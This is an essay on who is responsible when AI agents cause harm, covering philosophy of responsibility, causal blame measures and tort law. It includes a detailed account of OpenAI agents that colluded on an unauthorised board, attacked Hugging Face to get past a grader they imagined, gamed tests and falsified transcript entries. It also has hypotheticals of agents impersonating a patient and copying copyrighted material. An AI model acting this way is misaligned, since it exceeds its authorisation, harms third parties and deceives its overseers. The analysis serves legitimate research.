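These steps needn't all happen, or happen in this order. A narrow instruction can lead to a similar loss of control if the system keeps doing something other than what it was instructed to do.

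### Matthias's argument about learning machines

Andreas Matthias went further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that for some machines the trace fails altogether. One of his examples is a lift whose controls learn from the traffic in its building, and which one day leaves an executive stranded on an upper floor. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
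2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while people are using it.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict what it will later do.
4. So for some of what it does, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

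Taken literally, the argument doesn't apply to most current language models, because its second premise is false of them. Their developers finish training them before release, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A developer can therefore spend as long as it likes testing the exact model it will sell, which the maker of a learning lift cannot do.

Matthias also pointed out that a neural network doesn't store what it has learned as readable rules, so even its maker can't look up what it will do. This part of his argument still holds when the model has finished learning. The lack of readable rules limits what the developer can predict, but the developer still controls testing and release.

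A finished model can also be part of a system that keeps learning. An agent that saves notes may act differently in June than it did in March, and agents that read one another's notes can change one another's behaviour within hours. The second premise is then true of the agent, though not of the model inside it. This kind of learning is easier to control, because a deployer who knows the notes exist can read and delete them.

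### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents were sharing such notes when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI filled all three human roles, so the case shows how far the trace can weaken inside a single company.

Each agent was assigned to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and told that it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

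Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task. The designers of the exercise estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs couldn't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without breaking in, but they inferred from a published description of the exercise that a grader would read their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of them attacked an outside company, largely to learn how to get past this check. According to METR, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

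METR inferred this motive from the agents' written reasoning. It had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, allowing more than one motive for each. Of these, 97 were interested in the grader, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 cited an assignment from a fellow agent, and 21 wanted to help the others. The main motive was learning about the grader for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They also note that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

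OpenAI asked for a particular kind of break-in, but the agents sought a passing score, so the trace from its instructions to their actions weakened at the later steps. Training may have produced this substitution, since developers often reward models for passing tests, but how the behaviour arose was outside METR's remit. The agents' persistence is better documented, and OpenAI itself called the model behind about 95% of the participating agents the "highly-persistent internal model". Many agents ran for days, and when they found no way inside OpenAI's systems to get past the check they imagined, they looked outside those systems.

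Influence between agents did the most damage. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that stemmed from its orders. When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest, sometimes after others had pressed them to.

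It is hard to say that any particular agent caused the attack, but easy to say that the experiment as a whole did. Removing any one of the 700 agents would probably not have stopped the attack, while a single agent replayed without the messages might well not attack at all. OpenAI launched all the agents on a shared system that let them find one another, and METR believes that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone.

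The group also behaved like one of Matthias's learning machines. The models did not change between July 8 and July 13, but agents copied one another's methods, and those that arrived on July 11 found working techniques that nobody had on July 8. Testing a single agent on July 8 would have revealed little about what the group could do by July 11.

OpenAI had some warning. On June 26, agents that were already using an internal service to leave messages for one another gained administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on July 4, which prompted a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused several tests, dealt with the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. On July 7 it approved a restart, and by the following evening agents were communicating again.

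Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Whether anyone met the tracing condition depends on when people learned this and whether those who approved the restart were among them. A manager who knew about the boards could have foreseen that agents would cooperate in unplanned ways, but one who had heard only about a security weakness that engineers had fixed had much less reason to expect an attack on another company. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so we can't tell from its findings which description fits the people who approved the restart.

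The record of the attack is also slightly unreliable. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of transcripts. These were all small tests, and wherever METR saw agents reason about such tampering, they aimed to fool the automated grader rather than people. It could not rule out subtler changes. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts, and the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

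### Whether the agents did what they were told

In the investigators' interpretation, the agents attacked Hugging Face even though their written reasoning acknowledged that this was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched small samples of transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise, and found none. Scruples occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

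Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, objects to this way of describing AI systems. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have wills of their own, according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He said audit trails show that in "a lot of these circumstances" the systems "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that whoever wields it should suffer the consequences.

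Ferguson's claim was narrower than it may sound. He was answering a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal, not about Hugging Face, and he did not identify any audit trail in the remarks WCBM quotes. He also said "a lot of", which allows for exceptions.

Several facts about Hugging Face still support him. People at OpenAI told the agents to break into software and deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking. They also gave many agents a task that was unintentionally impossible, and let them keep trying for days. Even the orders that agents took from one another may have come from people indirectly, because a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

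Other facts are hard to reconcile with Ferguson's account. The instructions permitted one method against one target and ruled out everything else. A trainee locksmith told to open a practice lock is not following instructions if she breaks into the shop next door, even though both involve opening locks. The agents that risked failing their assigned task to help the others were clearly not doing what OpenAI had asked. If agents can alter their own records, an audit trail is also weaker evidence than Ferguson suggests, although the changes found so far are too small to affect what the records show overall.

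When the investigators write about an agent's motive, they are summarising text that it produced before acting, so their reading does not depend on the agents having wills or desires. Even if a sceptic treats that text as no more than output, the instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Ferguson's claim about instructions is separate from his claim about responsibility. OpenAI may well be responsible for the attack even though nobody there ordered it.

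The question of instructions matters most under laws that require intent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents' actions are not independent of their creators but doubts that hacking laws cover them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. If Ferguson's account applied to Hugging Face, prosecutors could look for the person who gave the order, but there may be no such person if the investigators are right. Consumer protection law is less demanding, and the FTC, one party to this disagreement, has reportedly opened an inquiry under its existing powers into OpenAI, Anthropic and the other party, METR.

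The hammer comparison also doesn't make clear whom Ferguson would blame when the maker and the user are different people. In 2024, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts, he opposed penalising the company Rytr for an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because any misuse would be by other people. That fits the comparison, since a shop that sells a hammer isn't usually responsible for what the buyer does with it. At OpenAI, by contrast, the same company made the tool and used it.

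Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, takes Ferguson's remarks to mean that liability falls on whoever gave the instruction, which inside a company is often its own team, and adds that liability also follows control. In an ordinary accident, the party that gave the instruction also had control. In Hennis's example, a sales team tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and it merges two that belong to different customers. The team gave the instruction, controlled the agent's access, and could have required a review. In the Hugging Face case, a rule based only on the instruction would have cleared OpenAI because the instructions excluded the attack, even though OpenAI still decided whether the agents ran, for how long, and what they could reach.

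### Whether responsibility moves to the developer

If control matters more than instructions, the trace may not weaken. The user of a self-directed system knows less about what it will do, but the people who built and released it knew that it would choose its own means and that they couldn't predict which. They could have tested it for longer, confined it more tightly or not released it. On this view, responsibility moves from the user to them, much as a drunk driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

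This objection is a good answer to Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine does if nobody can predict it. People who put an unpredictable machine to work can know that it is unpredictable, and they control whether to use it. If someone let a half-trained guard dog loose in a playground, nobody would excuse them for not knowing which child it would bite. The objection also explains how someone else can be to blame for the result when a user who set a harmless goal with reasonable care is not. It fits the Hugging Face case particularly well, since OpenAI knew before the restart that its agents had misused their access.

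The objection does not cover every case, and philosophers have found problems with tracing responsibility back to earlier choices even in humans. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who as a teenager sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees with great insensitivity and has no idea that he is doing anything wrong. Jeff seems blameworthy, but a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that it was enough that he could have foreseen treating people badly in some way.

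A developer is in much the same position as young Jeff. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, OpenAI's staff needed to foresee only that agents skilled at hacking might break into something they shouldn't, not that they would attack Hugging Face. That description covers most accidents with agents, but not a goal of a kind that nobody had yet observed.

Releasing an unpredictable system may also be a reasonable choice. The drunk driver is to blame because it is wrong to drink and then drive. Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly, publishes the failures it finds, limits what the agent can do and judges that the benefits greatly outweigh the remaining risk. If the agent then harms someone, the release is still a cause of the harm, and the developer may owe compensation. But the decision to release it was not wrong at the time, so the developer may not be to blame for the harm.

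"The developer" can also mean thousands of people. At OpenAI, some researchers had seen the message boards, security staff had investigated the outage, and someone approved the restart. A company's employees may together have all the understanding that the tracing condition requires, without ever having shared what they each knew. The company can still pay damages, but an investigator may find no individual to blame, except perhaps the managers who organised the work so that nobody knew everything relevant.

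Developers also lose much of their control once people can download a model and change its safeguards. Responsibility then falls mostly on the operator, who may also be the user, as in the matplotlib incident.

The objection is weakest when harm comes from several companies' agents acting together. OpenAI had launched every agent involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so its staff could have tested the agents as a group. If the 700 agents had belonged to fifty firms, each firm might have tested only its own agents and found them safe, and nobody would have decided to release the whole group.

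## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. If agents from fifty firms cause harm together, and agents from any forty would have been enough, the harm would have happened without any one firm's agents, so by this test no firm caused it. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure contributions that avoids this result.

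### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern start with an election in which 11 people vote. If Mr B wins 6–5, any of his six voters could have changed the result by switching sides. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped him win. They therefore count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it after some other votes had changed. The more changes this takes, the lower the voter's degree of responsibility:

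degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that contributor. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the winner's voters scores 1. In the 11–0 election five others would have to switch before a given voter's switch could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. Anyone who did not cause the outcome scores 0. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

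Suppose the residents of a block of flats pay into a repair fund. A property company runs an AI agent that pays the bills, and the caretaker sends it requests. After one request, the agent pays a roofer €10,000 for work he never did. The agent had access to the fund through two open credentials, one supplied by the property company and the other switched on by default in the developer's product.

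| Contributor | What must change before the payment depends on them | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker (user) | Nothing, because the agent would not have acted without his request | 0 | 1 |
| Property company (deployer) | Someone closes the developer's default credential | 1 | 1/2 |
| Developer | Someone withdraws the property company's credential | 1 | 1/2 |

These scores add up to 2. Each score measures how close the outcome came to depending on one contribution, and an outcome can depend fully on several contributions at once, so the scores need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, for example, each of the six voters in the majority scores 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Halving the scores in the payment example would produce shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, but it would assign half the responsibility to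 the caretaker even if his request was reasonable.

A log that identifies the credential the agent used would change the scores. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Once the analysis includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0. By the same reasoning, if the agent paid with the property company's credential, the developer scores 0 for leaving open another credential that was just as dangerous. The developer's score then depends on which credential the agent happened to try.

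The choice of what to include in the analysis can matter even more. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that a causal verdict holds only within a model of events, and that there may be no single right model. A factor left out of the model can't appear as a cause. If the investigator omits the bank, which could have queried a large payment to a new payee, its role goes unexamined. Halpern sees this dependence on a model as an advantage because it directs the argument to which model describes the world better, something lawyers already argue about.

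The measure also doesn't account for the size of a contribution. If one person piles 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another adds 100 pounds and the porch collapses, both get the same score. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions. An investigator who considers the property company's credential three times as important as the developer's default would then give them 3/4 and 1/4 instead of 1/2 each. But the formula includes no method for choosing the weights, so the investigator has to make the hardest judgement before applying it.

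*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. In the payment example, only the caretaker meets this test, because closing one credential would have left the other open. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner will be executed unless a clemency board and a governor both support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under this test, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a responsibility of 1/2.

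Jiang and Naumov also show that the order of decisions matters, because someone who acts later may be able to respond to earlier decisions. If the property company could see the developer's default credential during setup and switch it off, it could have prevented the payment by closing both. It would then be responsible under Jiang and Naumov's test and score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. A deployer who can inspect and change a product's defaults therefore has less of an excuse than one who can't.

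### Blame and what each person expected

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear, given what they believed before acting. To calculate it, one lists the situations the person thought possible, multiplies the probability of each by the person's degree of responsibility in it, and adds up the results.

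Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame in this sense doesn't depend on luck in the way the developer's score did.

The caretaker's blame depends heavily on what he asked for. Suppose he knew that the roofer had done no work and told the agent to "pay this invoice". He thought it 90% likely that the agent would pay and 10% likely that it would query the bill:

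0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Now suppose he told it only to "keep suppliers happy", and thought it 2% likely that the agent would pay for work nobody had done. His degree of blame is then 0.02, but his degree of responsibility is still 1, because the agent would have paid nothing without his request.

People can also be at fault for what they failed to expect. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. If a court judges him by what he believed, his blame for a patient's death is 0. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. If the court judges him by what he would then have believed, his blame is high. Likewise, if the caretaker had seen reports that one in five similar requests led to a wrongful payment, a court could reasonably replace his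 2% with 20%.

The calculation deliberately leaves out intentions and alternatives. A caretaker gets the same score whether he hoped for the 2% outcome or dreaded it, and whether or not a ten-second check could have prevented the payment. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, contrast this approach, which begins with events, with others that begin with the people or systems taking part and also consider motives, the norms in force and what the members of a group collectively know.

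Knowledge held across a group matters when one agent serves many users. Suppose the property company runs the same agent in 100 buildings, and every caretaker tells it to keep suppliers happy. If each run has a 2% chance of a wrongful payment and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful payment is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A caretaker sees one run and can reasonably expect it to go well. The property company can see all 100 and should expect about two to go wrong, though it can't tell which. As with foreseeability, its blame depends on whether one describes the particular accident or the kind of accident. Its blame is 0.02 × 1/2, or 0.01, for a wrongful payment in one named building, and 0.87 × 1/2, or about 0.43, for at least one wrongful payment somewhere.

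The 87% figure holds only if the runs are independent, and runs by copies of one agent often are not. If a single trick fools all of them, the company might face a 2% chance of 100 wrongful payments and a 98% chance of none. The average is still two, but the company would have much less reason to expect any particular month to go badly. After the first wrongful payment, the company should therefore check whether the cause could affect its other buildings.

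### The Operational Agency Graph

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a diagram for courts that combines causes with evidence of fault. Their Operational Agency Graph has a point for each person, company and AI agent, and an arrow for each way in which one influenced another. Each arrow has a label, such as "control prompt", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light.

Three kinds of evidence determine each contributor's share of responsibility. The goals built into a system are evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions and warnings of what they could foresee, and its safeguards of how much care they took. The AI agents in the diagram cannot be liable for anything, so their features matter only as evidence about the people and companies behind them.

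Mukherjee and Chang work through an invented case in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on trends in the renewable energy market. CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Arrows in the diagram run from the developer to CreatorBot, from the user to CreatorBot, and from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots.

The developer bears a large share of the responsibility because all three kinds of evidence count against it. It rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly and gave legal checks a lower priority. It had repeatedly found in its own tests that CreatorBot treated unlawful copying as the most efficient method, and the system's logs contained warnings of probable infringement before CreatorBot went ahead. The developer's only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although better filters were available.

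The user's arrow is light because the request was innocent and the product did not show that it had launched other agents. In a second version, the user's arrow is heavy too, because the user has read about CreatorBot's aggressive methods and tells it to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots carries the developer's responsibility forward, because the copying was the very danger the developer had created. An investigator could draw this arrow only if someone had recorded the hand-off between the agents.

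By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the user's degree of responsibility is 1 in both versions, because nothing would have happened without the request. The weights are more like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame, but they also reflect purpose and care, which makes them more useful to a court but less precise. Mukherjee and Chang give no rule for combining the three kinds of evidence, and say that a court could equally use a scale from 1 to 5. Their example is also easy, because all the evidence they invented points the same way. When both arrows are heavy, the diagram doesn't show how to divide the damages. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the user's malicious instruction could replace the developer's negligence as the legal cause, but that the developer might still be liable for making a tool so easy to exploit.

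In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, rental applicants alleged that SafeRent's automated scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with government housing vouchers. They said the scores gave too much weight to credit history and too little to the income that the vouchers guaranteed. Mukherjee and Chang draw one arrow for SafeRent's design of the scoring model and another for a landlord's decision to use it. Separate arrows are helpful here because the court let housing discrimination claims proceed against both SafeRent and the landlord.

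SafeRent settled in 2024 and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders in some of its products for five years. Mukherjee and Chang treat this as strong evidence that a less harmful design was feasible. The agreement shows that SafeRent could do business without those scores, but it is weak evidence of fault because companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

### Comparative fault and joint and several liability

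When courts award damages, they have to turn responsibility into amounts of money. Under comparative fault, the rule in most US states for negligence cases, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, totalling 100%. Suppose the caretaker asked the agent only to keep suppliers happy, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on him, 60% on the property company and 30% on the developer. Those percentages can't be derived from Chockler and Halpern's scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, because the jury is comparing how badly each party behaved.

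The injured party's own carelessness can also reduce what they recover. If the residents' committee had ignored a warning from the bank and the jury put 20% of the fault on the residents, they could recover only €8,000 of the €10,000. In many states they would recover nothing if their share reached about half.

The percentages do not determine who pays if one of the parties has no money, for example if the developer goes bankrupt and the residents bear no fault.

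| Rule | What the residents can collect | Who bears the developer's €3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €1,000 from the caretaker and €6,000 from the property company | The residents |
| Joint and several liability | The full €10,000 from the property company, for example | Mainly the property company |

Under joint and several liability, the property company could ask the other two to reimburse it for their shares, but it would bear the risk that they can't pay. Chockler and Halpern recognise that their measure fits poorly with this rule. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, their measure gives each child a score of 1/2. But American tort law has traditionally held that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury, so the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from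 Suzy if Billy is broke.

Many US states have since limited the rule. California, for example, generally keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills but makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides for joint and several liability when two or more companies are liable for the same damage.

One important advantage of the rule for harm from AI agents is that the residents need to establish only one party's liability to recover their money. That party then has a reason to pursue the others. The property company holds some of the logs and has contracts with its suppliers, so it can probably trace the payment further than the residents could. Companies can also agree by contract in advance which of them will finally bear a loss, without reducing what the victim can claim.

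The main objection to joint and several liability is that a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay everyone's share of the damages. Claimants have a reason to sue the richest company in the chain, which will often be the model's developer, even if a careless deployer caused most of the damage. But the rule applies only to parties that are themselves liable. A developer that took reasonable care, and that no strict liability rule covers, pays nothing, however rich it is.

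### How people assign blame

Juries often set the percentages in American cases, so it matters how ordinary people divide blame between a person and a machine. In the bank-hacking study by Carro and Lagnado described earlier, the average blame rating for the user fell from 87 to 50 out of 100 when the AI chose the means, and hardly changed further when it also chose the goal.

In two more experiments, Carro and Lagnado changed who or what else appeared in the story. The table gives the average blame ratings for versions in which Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack.

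| What readers learn about | Brown | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and the AI | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not mentioned |
| Brown, the AI and its developer | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Brown and an AI made of two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 for the language model, 79.3 for the tool that acts | Not mentioned |

The developer in this story had skipped security tests that could have anticipated the hack. Mentioning the developer reduced Brown's blame, even though the new version also said that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which should have made him look worse. It made no significant difference to the AI's blame. The drop in Brown's rating was only just statistically significant, so it is modest evidence on its own. When Brown ordered the hack, adding a developer that had ignored its own test results did not significantly reduce his blame, so a second wrongdoer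 seems to reduce the blame on careless users more than on criminal ones.

Describing the AI as two parts reduced Brown's blame even more, although he had done nothing different and the story included no new person. This shows how Halpern's point about models matters in practice. A defence lawyer who lists every component between the user's request and the harm may make the user look less blameworthy without offering any evidence about the user's conduct. Readers also blamed Brown more when they heard nothing about the developer, so a company may benefit if nobody mentions it at a trial.

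The choice of means probably matters more than the choice of goal because the wrongdoing lies in the means. Breaking into accounts harms a bank's customers, while asking for money or wanting influence does not. If the AI chose to break in, nothing Brown asked for was wrong, and it matters much less which of them first thought of raising money.

Readers also thought Brown could foresee much less when he did not name the crime, just as the caretaker's blame fell from 0.9 to 0.02 when he stopped naming the payment.

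In a related explanation, Carro and Lagnado suggest that people blame whoever acted knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint. An AI that carries out an order looks like a mechanism passing on the user's influence, unlike one that chooses for itself. Readers still did not treat the AI quite like a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack, his blame averaged 93.9, about 20 points more than the AI received for the same decision.

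Only the version in which Brown orders the hack calls him "malicious", which may account for part of the shift. A better comparison would include a user who wants a crime but keeps the request vague on purpose, like the restaurant owner who doesn't care how her agent ruins a rival. Taking over the goal may also have an effect that the study was too small to detect. The ratings varied so widely that the results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 13 points in Brown's blame.

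Carro and Lagnado let readers rate each party's blame without a fixed total, and the three ratings in the version with a developer add up to 187. A jury can assign only 100% in total, and none of it to the AI. The experiments therefore do not show whether jurors would assign the AI's share to the developer, the user or neither.

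## When no person is sufficiently at fault

A jury can divide fault only if somebody was at fault. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic asks its AI agent to fill Thursday's empty appointments. The agent writes to a hospital in a patient's name and cancels her knee operation, which leaves her free to attend. By the time anyone notices, the hospital has given her place away. She waits five months for another and never walks properly again.

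Suppose also that everyone took reasonable care. The developer tested the agent for impersonation in thousands of sessions, saw none, and told customers about the failures it did find. The clinic gave the agent only a diary and an email account, told it to write only to patients, and had a manager read its messages every evening. The receptionist's request was ordinary. A human receptionist who impersonated a patient would plainly be to blame, but it is hard to name anyone who is to blame when the agent does it.

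Such cases are probably rarer than defendants will claim. In most of the real accidents described so far, somebody had missed a warning or skipped an easy precaution. But agents will sometimes do terrible things even when the people who released and used them were careful.

### Whether a responsibility gap is a moral problem

A lot of harm is nobody's fault. When a storm blows a healthy tree onto a parked car, nobody finds it morally troubling that there is no one to blame. Philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps think AI is different because the act looks like wrongdoing, and because people chose to give the task to something they can't blame. Matthias had argued in general terms that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for it. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gave a stark example of the problem.

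Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determined its choice. The commander ordered the mission but not the attack on those soldiers. The aircraft can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

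In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the argument's assumption that commanders have no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm. Commanders don't choose each shot their human soldiers fire either, yet people hold them responsible for much of what happens under their command. This is a good reply about weapons, because a commander who sends one out knows that it will kill. It is less convincing about the clinic. The receptionist had some control, since she could have left the appointments empty, but she isn't to blame, because she had no reason to expect that filling them would cause someone to lose an operation.

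John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) starts with the victims of an apparent wrong, who want to see a wrongdoer punished. If a robot did it and no human deserves punishment, that desire has no proper target. Danaher fears that people will then pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law, though he also sees an opening for those who want the law to rely less on retribution. The bank-hacking study by Carro and Lagnado offers him some support, because readers blamed the AI more than its user when the AI chose to hack, although no court can punish an AI.

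Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), argues that anyone alarmed by this must say more exactly when gaps occur and explain why a gap would be bad. He thinks fears about the consequences are weaker than they seem. For example, if human receptionists at the clinic wrongly cancelled ten operations a year and agents only two, switching to agents would spare eight patients. The other two would have nobody to blame, but few people would accept eight more injuries to change that. Danaher can answer that the two patients still lack something they would otherwise have had. Even so, the comparison shows that a gap is at most one drawback among others, and Sparrow's flat prohibition is hard to extend from weapons to office work.

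Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that holding someone responsible can mean asking for reasons, attributing an act to someone's character or imposing a sanction, and that at least one of these will usually be available. He also thinks people can sensibly hold a machine to account in some ways, for instance by correcting it. The clinic could have the agent retrained or switched off, but that wouldn't necessarily mean blaming it, since people also throw away a kettle that gives electric shocks without blaming the kettle.

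Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped define meaningful human control, and Giulio Mecacci agree with Tigard that responsibility has several forms, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Their *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes four forms, any of which can be missing while the others are present.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the clinic's agent |
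|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Nobody could reasonably have expected the impersonation |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the act to those it affected | The receptionist can tell the patient what happened but not why |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A public hospital runs the agent and can't account for its choices |
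| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are moved to carry it out | The developer and the clinic each assume that the other is watching for impersonation |

If they are right, one form of responsibility doesn't make up for the lack of another. The distinction also makes the problem more manageable, because better records, staff training and clearly assigned duties can considerably narrow the last three gaps. These measures can also prevent some culpability gaps, because people who know their duties and neglect them are to blame. But they can't close the culpability gap that remains when everyone did what they should have done.

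### Ways to decide who pays

Unless the law shifts the cost of the patient's knee injury to someone else, she bears it herself. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several rules for such cases.

| Rule | Who pays the patient | What it encourages | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Nobody, unless she proves another ground for liability | Taking care and keeping proof of it | When everyone was careful |
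| Strict liability for the developer | The developer | Safer models and narrower releases | When useful products earn too little, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets |
| Vicarious liability for the deployer | The clinic | Careful choice and supervision of agents | When the deployer can't correct the model |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, funded by premiums | Whatever lowers the premium | When one fault causes thousands of claims |
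| Compensation fund | Everyone who pays the levy | Little, if all pay the same | When careless firms rely on careful ones |
| Legal status for the AI | The agent's own assets | Depends on who loses those assets | When the agent has none |

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, created by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), is the simplest of these rules. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers all three human roles. The bill defines AI as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs, so the rule applies to chatbots as well as agents.

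California's AB 316 was written to stop defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before the vote, found no defendant who had used this defence successfully. Its only example of an attempt is a Canadian case about Air Canada's chatbot. The Assembly had already passed the bill by 70 votes to 1.

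The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. An amendment of September 2, 2025 addressed much of this objection. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or company.

The clinic's patient would therefore gain little. In a negligence claim, she must still prove that the clinic or the developer owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. The clinic can't plead that the agent acted alone, but it can show that it limited what the agent could do, read its messages and had no reason to expect impersonation, and she loses if the jury believes this. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because it stops defendants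 from using an AI's autonomy as a defence in itself but otherwise leaves negligence law unchanged.

### Whether existing tort law is enough

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, may need only modest changes to cope with AI agents. Unlike scholars who regard AI as uniquely disruptive, he thinks it is in most respects like other products, and that courts have solved similar problems before. He accepts, though, that some systems are unusually complex and opaque, and that many of their benefits go to people who don't pay for them.

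His example for causation is medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. In such cases, some courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance.

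The same method could use replays. Suppose the clinic's agent impersonates patients in 3% of replays, and a version trained without one careless batch of examples does so in 2%. Two out of three impersonations would have happened anyway, so a patient who was impersonated can't show that the careless batch more likely than not caused it. Under a proportional rule, she could still recover about a third of her damages.

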